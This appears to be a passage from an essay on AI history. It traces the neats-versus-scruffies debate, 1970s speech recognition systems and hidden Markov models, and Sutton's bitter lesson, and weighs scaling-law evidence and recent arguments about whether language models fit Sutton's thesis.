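He illustrated this with a small network from Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 book. It had to output "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs was 1, and "no" otherwise. It learned this after 2,232 training cycles, each using one of the four possible input pairs. Was that impressive, because nobody had programmed the answer, or feeble, because it took so long?

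The task is interesting because the simplest networks can't do it. A single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. For the unit to output "yes" when only one input is 1, each weight must exceed the threshold by itself. For it to output "no" when both inputs are 0, the threshold can't be below zero. But then the two weights together must also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1.

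Papert and Minsky had proved many results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Many people read it as showing that neural networks were a dead end, but Papert insisted that he and Minsky had been asking what networks were good for. For instance, a small network of the simplest type could easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one could tell whether a drawing was a single connected object. They also proved that learning two tasks in the same network can be arbitrarily harder than learning each separately. In a mild case of this, the small network learns to say "yes" only to 1 and 0, or only to 0 and 1, much more easily than it learns to say "yes" to both.

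He concluded from this that networks "scale very badly", and pointed out that the new demonstrations were all toy-sized. The theorems were correct, but his forecast was wrong, because networks with many layers improved enormously as people made them bigger, long before anyone had a theory predicting it. Papert's point about the tiger is still a good one, though. One learning rule can train a network to translate French and to play chess, but knowing the rule does not explain how the network does either, or why one task is harder for it than another.

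### A neat theory of mess

Sloman made the most careful argument for expecting mess. He wrote in the newsgroup thread by Engelson and colleagues that he liked neat theories, but thought there was a neat theory of why working minds must be scruffy.

A mind that has to act quickly can't work everything out afresh each time, so it stores its conclusions. If you believe that your friend Ann lives in Leeds, you may conclude that she can feed her brother's cat, that she will come to a party in Leeds, and that you can stay with her in June. The world changes and you see only a small part of it, so some of your beliefs will be wrong. Suppose Ann moves to Bristol. By the time you hear about it, her old address has affected many of your other beliefs, and you probably don't remember which ones.

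Looking for contradictions could reveal the damage, but Sloman argues next that this is intractable in a large store of information. Comparing beliefs in pairs is not enough. Any two of the statements "Ann is at home or at work", "Ann is not at home" and "Ann is not at work" can be true together, but all three can't. In general, testing a set of statements about 100 yes-or-no facts for contradictions can require checking up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Programs can usually avoid most of that work, but, as with Chapman's harder planning problems, no known method does so in the worst cases.

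Even when a mind finds a contradiction, working out what to undo is intractable too. So it repairs its beliefs piecemeal, when they cause trouble, and the mess grows throughout its life. Only an infinitely fast brain could avoid this. Sloman suggested that this is one reason people are not immortal, since it is easier to start again with a new person than to keep patching an old one.

In the late 1970s, Doyle built a program that recorded why it held each belief, so that withdrawing one also withdrew whatever depended on it. Such records help, but they take time and space, and when several assumptions lead to a contradiction, the program still has to choose which one to give up. Lenat's staff had the same difficulty with Cyc and stopped trying to keep its whole knowledge base consistent.

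Sloman makes a convincing case against the idea that a mind ends up with simple contents. But a very simple program could fill up with messy beliefs, so his argument leaves open whether a simple method could produce a mind.

### The case for tidiness

In 1989 Sloman debated this with Alan Bundy, who worked on automated reasoning at Edinburgh. Their papers appeared in *Evolving knowledge in natural science and artificial intelligence* (1990), edited by Tiles, McKee and Dean. Sloman recalled that Bundy was more optimistic about the prospects for neatness.

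Bundy's writings from the period defend neatness mainly as a way of doing research. In *What kind of field is AI?*, Bundy (1990) complained that AI researchers could not agree on what good work was. When he chaired the programme of a major conference, the referees disagreed about acceptance for more than half of the papers. Many programs worked only on the example in the thesis that described them. A paper about a program for diagnosing bee diseases might discuss the diseases at length and then mention that the author had "built a rule based system", which gave other researchers nothing to build on.

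Bundy's remedy was to treat the development of techniques as a field of its own, separate from psychology and from commercial products. Unlike a theory of human psychology, a technique can't be true or false, just as internal combustion can't. It should be judged on whether it is clear, powerful, complete and correct. Bundy thought Occam's razor should apply as it does in other sciences, so a simpler technique is better, other things being equal.

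Bundy did not expect people to start with the neat version. Suppose someone builds, by trial and error, a program that invents Chinese recipes. It probably contains a routine that finds an existing recipe with ingredients similar to the new ones. The next step is to extract that routine, restate it in a general form, work out its properties and try it on other problems. In an earlier reply to Schank, in *The Nature of AI*, Bundy (1983) called this "teasing out neat techniques from scruffy programs". Chapman did this for planners. This approach is also compatible with Sloman's argument, because a neat technique can operate on messy beliefs.

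Nils Nilsson, another prominent neat, also saw different roles for neats and scruffies. The encyclopedia article *Neats and scruffies* reports that in a 1983 presidential address he said the field needed both, though he wanted programs to hold much of their knowledge in a form like logic. In his 2009 history of AI, he added that scruffies are better at exploring beyond established theory, while neats codify what the field has learned so that people can teach and remember it.

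McCarthy wanted tidy contents for a more practical reason. The advice taker would have held each fact as a separate statement, so a person could have corrected a mistake by changing one line. When a fact is built into procedures, someone has to find and rewrite every procedure that depends on it. Neural networks have turned out to be capable without tidy contents, but McCarthy was right that untidy contents are harder to correct. A language model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, and it is hard to find a particular false belief and correct it without changing anything else.

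Marr thought it depended on the problem. In a 1977 essay, which Partridge and Wilks (1990) reprinted in *The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguished problems that have a clean theory from those that don't. A clean theory states what a system has to compute and why, separately from any particular way of computing it. Judging depth with two eyes is a good candidate for a problem with such a theory. The brain has to work out which point in the left eye's image matches which point in the right eye's. Marr and Tomaso Poggio showed that two facts about the world greatly narrow down the possible matches: a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth. Any method that uses these facts well can solve the problem, whether it runs on neurons or a computer.

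Marr gave predicting how a protein folds as an example of a problem that might have no simple theory. Many forces act on the chain at once, and most of them are decisive at some point, so a theory that leaves some out will go wrong, and there may be no description of the process simpler than the process itself.

He thought most AI programs treated their problems as if they were of this kind. The danger was that a pile of special-purpose mechanisms could hide an undiscovered clean theory. But there is no general way to tell in advance which problems have a clean theory, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. So even if Sloman was right that Marr's attempt to make vision neat failed, vision might still have a neat theory.

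## Did the neats win in the 1990s?

By the 1990s the best speech recognisers were based on a few equations from probability theory, even though speech recognition looks like the kind of problem for which Marr thought there might be no clean theory. The sound that reaches a microphone depends on the speaker's accent, the neighbouring words, the topic and the noise in the room, all at once. These recognisers became a standard example for the view that the neats had won.

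### DARPA's speech programme

In 1971 a study group chaired by Newell proposed a five-year research programme, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it. By 1976 a system was to understand continuous speech from many cooperative speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. To make this easier, the group allowed a quiet room, a good microphone, an artificial grammar and a narrow task. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that the group also recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from the raw sound up to the meaning. People expected the higher levels to need breakthroughs in AI.

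Raj Reddy's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of speech recognition systems. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and tested guesses about what the speaker had said. For spoken chess moves, the meaning module used the board position to reject guesses that made no sense. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the system got 21% of sentences wrong after careful training for chess, but averaged 69% wrong over a wide range of tasks.

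Hearsay-II extended the same idea. Its modules wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where one might post the syllable "ing", another the word "flying" and a third a phrase containing it. Each guess had a credibility rating, and a scheduler gave computing time to the most promising ones. The design was carefully organised but scruffy, because the modules could be completely different kinds of program and the formulas for combining their ratings were ad hoc.

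In 1974, James Baker demonstrated Dragon at the same laboratory. He put knowledge of sounds, words and grammar into one large network, in which every path was a permitted sentence pronounced in a particular way. Dragon searched all the paths in parallel for the one that best matched the sound. It got 51% of sentences wrong, a clear improvement on Hearsay-I, but took five to ten times as long.

Bruce Lowerre then tried to find out which design choices had mattered. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes a system that kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one point in it to the next. Harpy also abandoned Dragon's exhaustive search. It worked through the sound from left to right, and at each step discarded any path whose score was too far below the best one. It kept many paths and slowed down when several had similar scores, and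 kept few when one was clearly ahead. This method, called beam search, typically had to match only about 3% of the network's 15,000 points.

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reproduces the final results. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") came from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), and the fourth system from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

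| System | Test sentences | Average number of possible next words | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met DARPA's goals. HWIM and the SDC system scored very poorly, but they had a harder task because their grammars allowed several times as many words at each point. Harpy and Hearsay-II are comparable because their builders tested them on the same task with the same data. Even that comparison is unreliable, since 9% of 22 sentences is only two. Reddy gives 16% for Hearsay-II with the same simple grammar, on about 100 sentences from its training data.

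Erman and his co-authors, who had built Hearsay-II, offered three explanations for its defeat. Because Harpy's network was ready before anyone spoke, the program could consider more possibilities at once and was less likely to discard the right one. Harpy also had better rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Finally, its builders had debugged and tuned it far more, partly because each test used so few resources.

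### Does Sutton's version fit?

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, uses this competition as evidence that computation beats human knowledge. In his account, many entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract, but they lost to entrants using newer, more statistical methods, which were based on hidden Markov models and did much more computation.

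The 1976 results don't fit Sutton's version very well. Harpy used the same hand-built grammar as Hearsay-II and better hand-built rules for the boundaries between words. It also needed the least computation of the four systems to recognize speech, although preparing its network took 13 hours of computer time. But Sutton is right that a wide, uniform search beat a clever arrangement of specialist modules, and Harpy did learn its templates for individual sounds from recordings.

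Accounts differ on whether Harpy was a hidden Markov model. Huang and his co-authors describe Dragon, Harpy and a later system, Sphinx, as all built on hidden Markov processes. But Reddy, one of those co-authors, wrote in about 1977 that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model, and Lowerre wrote in his thesis that Harpy had no transition probabilities. The documents from the time are better evidence, and by their account Harpy inherited the structure of Dragon's model without its probabilities.

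Dragon's improvement on Hearsay-I fits Sutton's account much better, because a statistical method won by doing more computation. A 1987 DARPA contest also fits it much better. Sutton seems to have compressed about fifteen years of speech research into one competition.

### How a hidden Markov model works

A recogniser has a recording and wants the most probable sequence of words. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, turns this into quantities that are easier to estimate:

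P(words given sound) = P(sound given words) × P(words) ÷ P(sound)

P(sound) is the same for every candidate word sequence, so dividing by it can't change which one scores highest. The best sequence is therefore the one that maximises P(sound given words) × P(words).

Suppose the program has to decide whether someone said "tell Bob" or "till Bob". The recording fits "till" slightly better, with a probability of 0.003 against 0.002. But people say "tell Bob" ten times as often in this setting, with a probability of 0.001 against 0.0001. Multiplying each phrase's two probabilities gives 0.000002 for "tell Bob" and 0.0000003 for "till Bob", so the program chooses "tell Bob" without anyone having written a rule about when "till" makes sense.

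A hidden Markov model can supply the probability of the sound. It assumes that the speaker passes through a series of states the listener can't observe, that each state produces sounds with certain probabilities, and that the next state depends only on the present one.

For a tiny example, let the two states be "vowel" and "consonant", and let the program hear only whether each slice of sound is loud or quiet. Vowels are loud with probability 0.8 and consonants with probability 0.3. Either state is equally likely at the start. From one slice to the next, the speaker stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The program hears loud, quiet, loud. Here are three of the eight possible histories:

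| Hidden states | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| vowel, vowel, vowel | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.041 |
| consonant, consonant, consonant | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.020 |
| vowel, consonant, vowel | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.009 |

Taken alone, the quiet slice in the middle sounds like a consonant. But two switches in such a short time are unlikely, so the model assigns a higher probability to a single long vowel with a quiet moment in it. None of the other five histories has a probability above 0.013. The probabilities of all eight add up to 0.105, which is the probability of hearing this sound under the model.

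Real recognisers typically measure the sound 100 times a second. Even with two states, one second of speech has 2<sup>100</sup> possible histories. Because the future depends only on the present state, the program can discard everything except the best history leading to each state. It then has only four possible steps to check per measurement, or about 400 for the whole second.

A training program learns these probabilities from recordings. It starts with rough values and uses them to work out which states probably produced which slices. It then recalculates the values from those estimates and repeats the process. Because the program estimates the states itself, nobody has to mark where each sound begins. Mathematicians have proved that no round makes the model fit the recordings worse.

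Linguists disliked applying this to whole sentences because they knew no human language has a grammar that simple. Huang and his co-authors reply that the model is meant as an approximation, not a description of how language really works. If something earlier in the sentence matters, the designer can add states that record it. This is a good reply, but it gives up one thing neats usually wanted from a theory, a true account of its subject.

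### Jelinek and Pearl

A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek went furthest in replacing linguistic rules with statistics. Jelinek joked that the group's speech recognition system improved every time he fired a linguist. According to *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s partly to find new uses for its mainframe computers.

To estimate P(words), the group counted which words follow which in a large body of text. If "supreme" appears 1,000 times and "court" comes next in 700 of them, the model gives "court" a probability of 0.7 after "supreme". Enough text was hard to find before the web. The best source turned out to be 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed into machine-readable form while fighting an antitrust case.

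By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. IBM then applied similar statistics to translation. The linguist Yorick Wilks called the statistical approach "big data, small program". By about 1992 it had moved into the mainstream of language processing, and by the end of the decade ordinary personal computers could take dictation.

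Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles applied probability to knowledge and reasoning, the neats' traditional subjects. His 1988 book set out Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each fact to those it directly influences. Each fact has a small table of how probable it is, given the facts that point to it.

A complete table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts needs more than a million numbers, but a Bayesian network needs at most 160 if no fact depends directly on more than three others. The networks also handle conclusions that have to be withdrawn when new information arrives, which had caused trouble for logic. For example, wet grass makes rain more probable, but learning that the sprinkler was on makes it less probable again. The ordinary rules of probability produce this drop without a special exception.

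Pearl and Jelinek both used probability, but they disagreed about where knowledge should come from. Pearl imagined experts deciding which facts influence which, so that a program could explain its conclusions by pointing to meaningful links. He has since dismissed much of modern machine learning as curve fitting. His networks were as neat as anything McCarthy produced and could contain just as much hand-built knowledge.

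### A score for everyone

For decades nobody could settle arguments between such approaches. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how little DARPA knew about the AI research it was funding. They quote an official history in which DARPA's managers judged projects by researchers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech, proposed a competition. Every team would run its program on the same recordings, which it had never heard, and the one that transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. Using common test data made it possible to tell which method was better. The earlier speech programme had numerical goals too, but most of its systems worked on different tasks, so their scores could not be compared in this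 way.

Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, organised the first contest in 1987. A hidden Markov model from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon. The next year, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based approach decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build the BBN model, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists used to dismiss such models as "dumb engineering". Reddy's laboratory had also begun building a hidden Markov system, Sphinx, in 1987.

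The score was crude, since a program lost as much for missing "the" as for missing "not" and got no credit for understanding anything. One researcher complained that it was like going back to first grade. But both sides had to accept the result, and the practice of scoring programs spread to translation, information retrieval and vision. Eventually, leading machine learning conferences rarely accepted a paper that didn't beat the best previous score.

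This changed what counted as success. A method could now succeed even if it met none of Bundy's criteria for a good technique and did not help explain how people think, which was what Schank cared about. The probabilists beat the scruffies by the scruffies' own standard, which was whether a program works.

Koch and Peterson point out that researchers in this period still worked on theory, developing proofs about how much data a learning program needs and how well it will do on new cases. In the mid-1990s many of them switched to support vector machines, a method that combined high scores with attractive theoretical guarantees. Computers were still too slow and data too scarce for one kind of method to win everywhere, so elegance could still help researchers choose between methods with similar scores.

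### The textbook changes its mind

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and it quickly became the standard textbook. In the second edition (2003), a section on the years since 1987 is titled "AI becomes a science". In it, they write that researchers now build on existing theories and rely on theorems or careful experiments more than on intuition. In a footnote, they add that some people call the change a "victory of the neats".

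Most accounts cite the 2003 edition for this footnote, although some trace it back to 1995. Russell and Norvig did not quite endorse the phrase. They thought both approaches were important, and left open whether a new scruffy idea would upset the field again. In the fourth edition (2020), they replaced that last remark, suggesting instead that the emphasis on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) may mark a resurgence of the scruffies. This makes sense, because training large networks involves much trial and error.

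Pamela McCorduck was less cautious in 2004, when she wrote that AI enjoyed a "Neat hegemony" of people who thought logic or mathematics the best way to express machine intelligence. Her phrase combines two groups that fared very differently. The neats of the 1970s were mostly logicians, and their programme did not win. The winners came largely from statistics and engineering, and IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI. George Luger's *Preface* to the fifth edition of a rival textbook concludes that the old dichotomy "has proven far too simple".

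Scruffy work also continued. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory from 1997, built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of planning from a detailed internal model. By the early 2000s, a company he founded with his students had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners in homes.

### One victory, two morals

Russell and Norvig offer speech recognition as their example of AI becoming rigorous. Sutton offers it as an example of computation defeating human insight.

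Russell and Norvig are right that mathematics helped hidden Markov models succeed. More computing power would have let Hearsay-II consider more guesses, but the system still would not have learned from data. The training procedure for hidden Markov models used extra recordings to improve the models' probabilities, and Bayes' theorem gave a principled way to weigh the sound against the likely words. Russell and Norvig also attribute the models' success to training on a large collection of real speech.

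HWIM shows why that second reason matters. Its designers used Bayes' theorem to combine the ratings from its modules, and they could prove that one of their search strategies would find the highest-rated sentence first. It still misunderstood 56% of its test sentences. Its task was unusually hard, but proving that a search finds the highest-rated sentence doesn't help much if the ratings are wrong.

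Sutton is right about what held the statistical methods back. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and Makhoul blamed their bad reputation mainly on slow computers and scarce training data. Huang and his co-authors, who helped to build several of the systems, likewise named statistical learning, training data and computing power as the main causes of progress. But Sutton leaves out how much human knowledge the winning systems kept. People still chose the phonemes and the features of the sound to measure, though neural networks later took over part of that work.

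The two morals are compatible because they concern different parts of the same system. The insight that lost was mostly about English, while the mathematics that won was a theory of how to learn from examples and weigh evidence, which would have worked equally well for another language, such as Finnish.

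## What exactly does the bitter lesson claim?

Sutton's argument depends on this division between insight into a subject and a theory of how to learn one. Most of his two-page essay consists of four case histories, on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He makes the general argument only in the first paragraph and the last three, and people who know the essay by reputation often get parts of the argument wrong.

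### The argument

Sutton summarizes the history in four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation. The lesson is bitter because researchers had wanted the knowledge-based approach to succeed.

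Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation. Moore's law usually refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, but he means the broader trend, an exponential fall in the cost of each calculation. Most researchers work as if they will never have a faster computer. If computing power stayed fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

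This can happen even when each researcher chooses sensibly. A doctoral student with four years and one computer may well get the best results by building some expert knowledge into a program. If every student does the same, the field spends decades on work that soon becomes obsolete.

Sutton writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks they usually do. Researchers who work on one have less time for the other, and they become committed to their approach. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to speed up or enlarge. For example, a chess program that consults a thousand hand-written rules about every position has time to examine fewer positions. Six days after Sutton's essay, Rodney Brooks opened a separate dispute in *A Better Lesson* (2019) about how much human design the winning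 systems still needed.

The first of Sutton's two conclusions is that researchers should rely on methods that keep improving as computation grows. Search and learning are the only two he knows of that seem to do so without limit. With twice the compute, a search program can try twice as many possibilities, and a learning program can train on more examples or adjust more internal numbers. A program that follows a fixed set of rules would only give the same answers sooner.

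His second conclusion is that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that we should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple accounts of space, objects, symmetries or other agents. He argues that this complexity belongs to the outside world and is endless, so nobody can finish building it in. People should instead build in only the methods that can discover it. He adds that building in our own discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

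His reasons don't fully support this. If the contents of a mind are endlessly complex, engineers should not try to write them by hand. But that complexity may also mean that someone who wants to understand a finished mind needs simple approximations.

Sutton also comes close to breaking his own rule. He lists symmetries among the things not to build in, yet he approves of modern vision networks, which he says use only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution builds in an assumption about space that is itself a symmetry. It applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so a network that learns to spot a cat's ear in one corner can spot it in another.

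Assumptions like this make up a system's *inductive bias*, which favours some solutions before the system has seen any data. Every learning system needs some, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16 if each number is double the last, or 14 if the gaps grow by two. The lesson must therefore allow some built-in assumptions. A more defensible version is to build in few, and only those that will still help when there is much more computation. Sutton gives no test for identifying such assumptions in advance.

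### Two curves that cross

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Let C be the amount of compute, where C = 1 is the amount available today. Suppose a knowledge-based method has an error rate of 0.2 × C<sup>−0.05</sup> and a general method has one of 0.5 × C<sup>−0.15</sup>. The knowledge-based method has a much lower error rate today, but each doubling of compute cuts its error by only about 3%, compared with about 10% for the general method.

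| Compute | Knowledge-based error | General error | Years, doubling every two years | Years, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 15.9% | 25.1% | 13 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 17.7% | 20 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 27 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 6.3% | 40 | 10 |

The errors are equal when C<sup>0.1</sup> = 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, so C is 2.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9,500. Reaching that takes about 13 doublings. At one doubling every two years, this is about 26 years, and at one every six months, it is under seven. At the slower rate, a student who chooses the general method has an error of 41% after four years, compared with 19% for one who chooses the knowledge-based method.

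Suppose we now add enough knowledge to the rival to halve its error at every level of compute. The crossing moves to 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, ten doublings later. At the slower rate, the extra knowledge delays the crossing by 20 years. That delay could be well worth having, but the general method still overtakes the rival eventually.

The result changes if built-in knowledge halves the general method's error without changing its exponent, because the method with that knowledge is then better at every level of compute. In this model, built-in knowledge is therefore a disadvantage in the long run only if it also makes error fall more slowly as compute grows, and historical evidence is needed to show that it usually does. Sutton's claim is somewhat stronger, since he says that progress from built-in knowledge eventually levels off, while the knowledge-based method's error in this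 model keeps falling slowly.

The calculation also casts doubt on his timing. At the slower rate it gives 26 years, which is much longer than a research project. The faster rate is close to what happened in the deep learning era. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. But much of that growth came from companies spending more, not from cheaper computation, and budgets can't keep multiplying at that pace.

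The bitter lesson is hard to refute because Sutton puts no date on "the long run". Whenever a knowledge-based system is ahead, a defender of the lesson can reply that general methods have not overtaken it yet. Measuring how fast each approach is improving would be better evidence than checking which is currently ahead.

### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay contains no such measurements. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published some in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, and is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that came next. Kaplan and his colleagues found that the loss fell as a power of the compute used for training, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about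 11%. Some of the trends they found held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Within wide limits, the shape of the network made little difference.

The exponent happens to equal the one in the invented knowledge-based curve, but the match means nothing because loss and error rate are different quantities. The exponent does show that a general method can improve quite slowly and still transform a field.

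Kaplan's group had recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. One of their fits was:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 ÷ D<sup>0.28</sup>

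N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion values and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion values, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss was 1.94, and it beat Gopher on most tests. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data and got rather different constants, but they confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

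Later measurements cover more than learning from text. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model got steadily better at competition mathematics with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. These correspond roughly to Sutton's learning and search. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study the reinforcement learning part. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, levelling off at a ceiling as compute increased. Many design choices only affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but others changed the ceiling. This counts against reading Sutton as saying that a general method improves without limit whatever its details.

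All this supports the lesson's claim that general methods keep improving. It supports the comparison with hand-built knowledge much less, because these studies mostly compare neural networks with other neural networks, and none includes the hand-built knowledge base Cyc. We also can't tell from a smooth fall in average loss when a model will be able to write a proof or run a business, and the trend in past models may not continue.

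Hoffmann's formula implies another limit, which is the amount of data. With 1.4 trillion tokens of text, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.85. More compute keeps helping only if there is more data to learn from, and the amount of text people have written is limited.

### Are language models a case of the lesson?

Many people consider language models the bitter lesson's greatest success. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, every neural network is now an example of the lesson, and scale was the main reason for each advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6.

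Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also put in a great deal of human knowledge. Adding more of that knowledge makes them better, which feels good, just as it did for earlier researchers. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost.

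The comparison with older systems is inexact. Lenat's staff had to write Cyc's assertions by hand and keep adding machinery to make them usable. Language models train on web text that people wrote for other reasons, and a model can train on twice as much of it without any change to its learning rule. So two of Sutton's reasons for thinking that human knowledge hinders AI research, the labour and the added complexity, hardly apply here. The remaining problems are the limited supply of text and the danger that researchers become too attached to it.

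Sutton's more basic objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. For him, intelligence means achieving goals, and a goal makes some actions better than others. An agent learns from experience by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. He argued that a language model has no goal in the world and doesn't learn from being surprised. Patel replied that models do notice mistakes while working through a problem and try another approach. Sutton wasn't persuaded, because nothing that happens in a conversation makes a lasting change to the model.

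Sutton made a related case with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can produce broad competence but limits how capable a system can become. Suppose an AI system invents cake recipes. It can learn that a strange-looking recipe is delicious if people bake the cake and report how it tastes, but not if an expert scores the recipe only by reading it. They also write that an AI that had learned only from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have needed experiments to find a better explanation.

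AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from Silver and Sutton's own tradition, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies that human players then adopted. But Silver and Sutton admit that programs of this kind did not get from games and simulations, where the rules and rewards are clear, to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Language models offered that breadth, and most researchers switched to them. Silver and Sutton think that in switching, the field lost systems that could discover their own knowledge.

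### The defenders' answer

Patel did not dispute that most future compute will go into learning from experience. He asked why that learning could not start from a language model. A program that learns by trial and error needs to succeed occasionally, or it never gets a reward to learn from. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and only one of ten options is right at each step. Random guessing succeeds once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. A program that has learned enough from human text to choose correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts.

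Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been. He thought this was because people get locked into it, though he admitted that he was speculating about the psychology. He also denied that imitation plays much part in natural learning. Squirrels don't go to school, he said, and language is a thin layer on top of what humans share with other animals. Patel objected that humans can go to the moon and squirrels can't. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton agreed about the seals but still thought that imitation was a small addition to trial and error.

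One of Silver and Sutton's own examples supports Patel. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton's point is that experience supplied a thousand times as much data, but starting from human knowledge did not prevent the program from going beyond it.

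The evidence has since grown much stronger. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. It is 17 million lines long, and several independent programs have checked it, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A system that began with human text can therefore help produce knowledge that no human had.

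Sutton could reply that mathematics is different, as he told Patel. A proof follows from its assumptions, so a computer can search for one and check it without learning anything new about the physical world. Understanding AI similarly questions whether this kind of ability extends far beyond mathematics and programming, and gives the example of a hypothetical model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. It is reasonable to doubt how far the method will go, but Patel has the stronger argument so far on the narrower question of whether human text is a bad place to start.

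### What Sutton has said since

In a 2026 talk, Sutton gave a version of his objection that is easier to accept. He argued that discovery requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and that "pure" generative AI can generate variations but can't evaluate them. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he made an exception for systems that can test their output, and named AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code as capable of true discovery. Claude Code runs on a language model, so he is objecting here to models that only imitate, which describes fewer and fewer of the leading systems.

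He is more critical of how today's networks learn. In 2025, he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. In July 2026 he left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The lab aims to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

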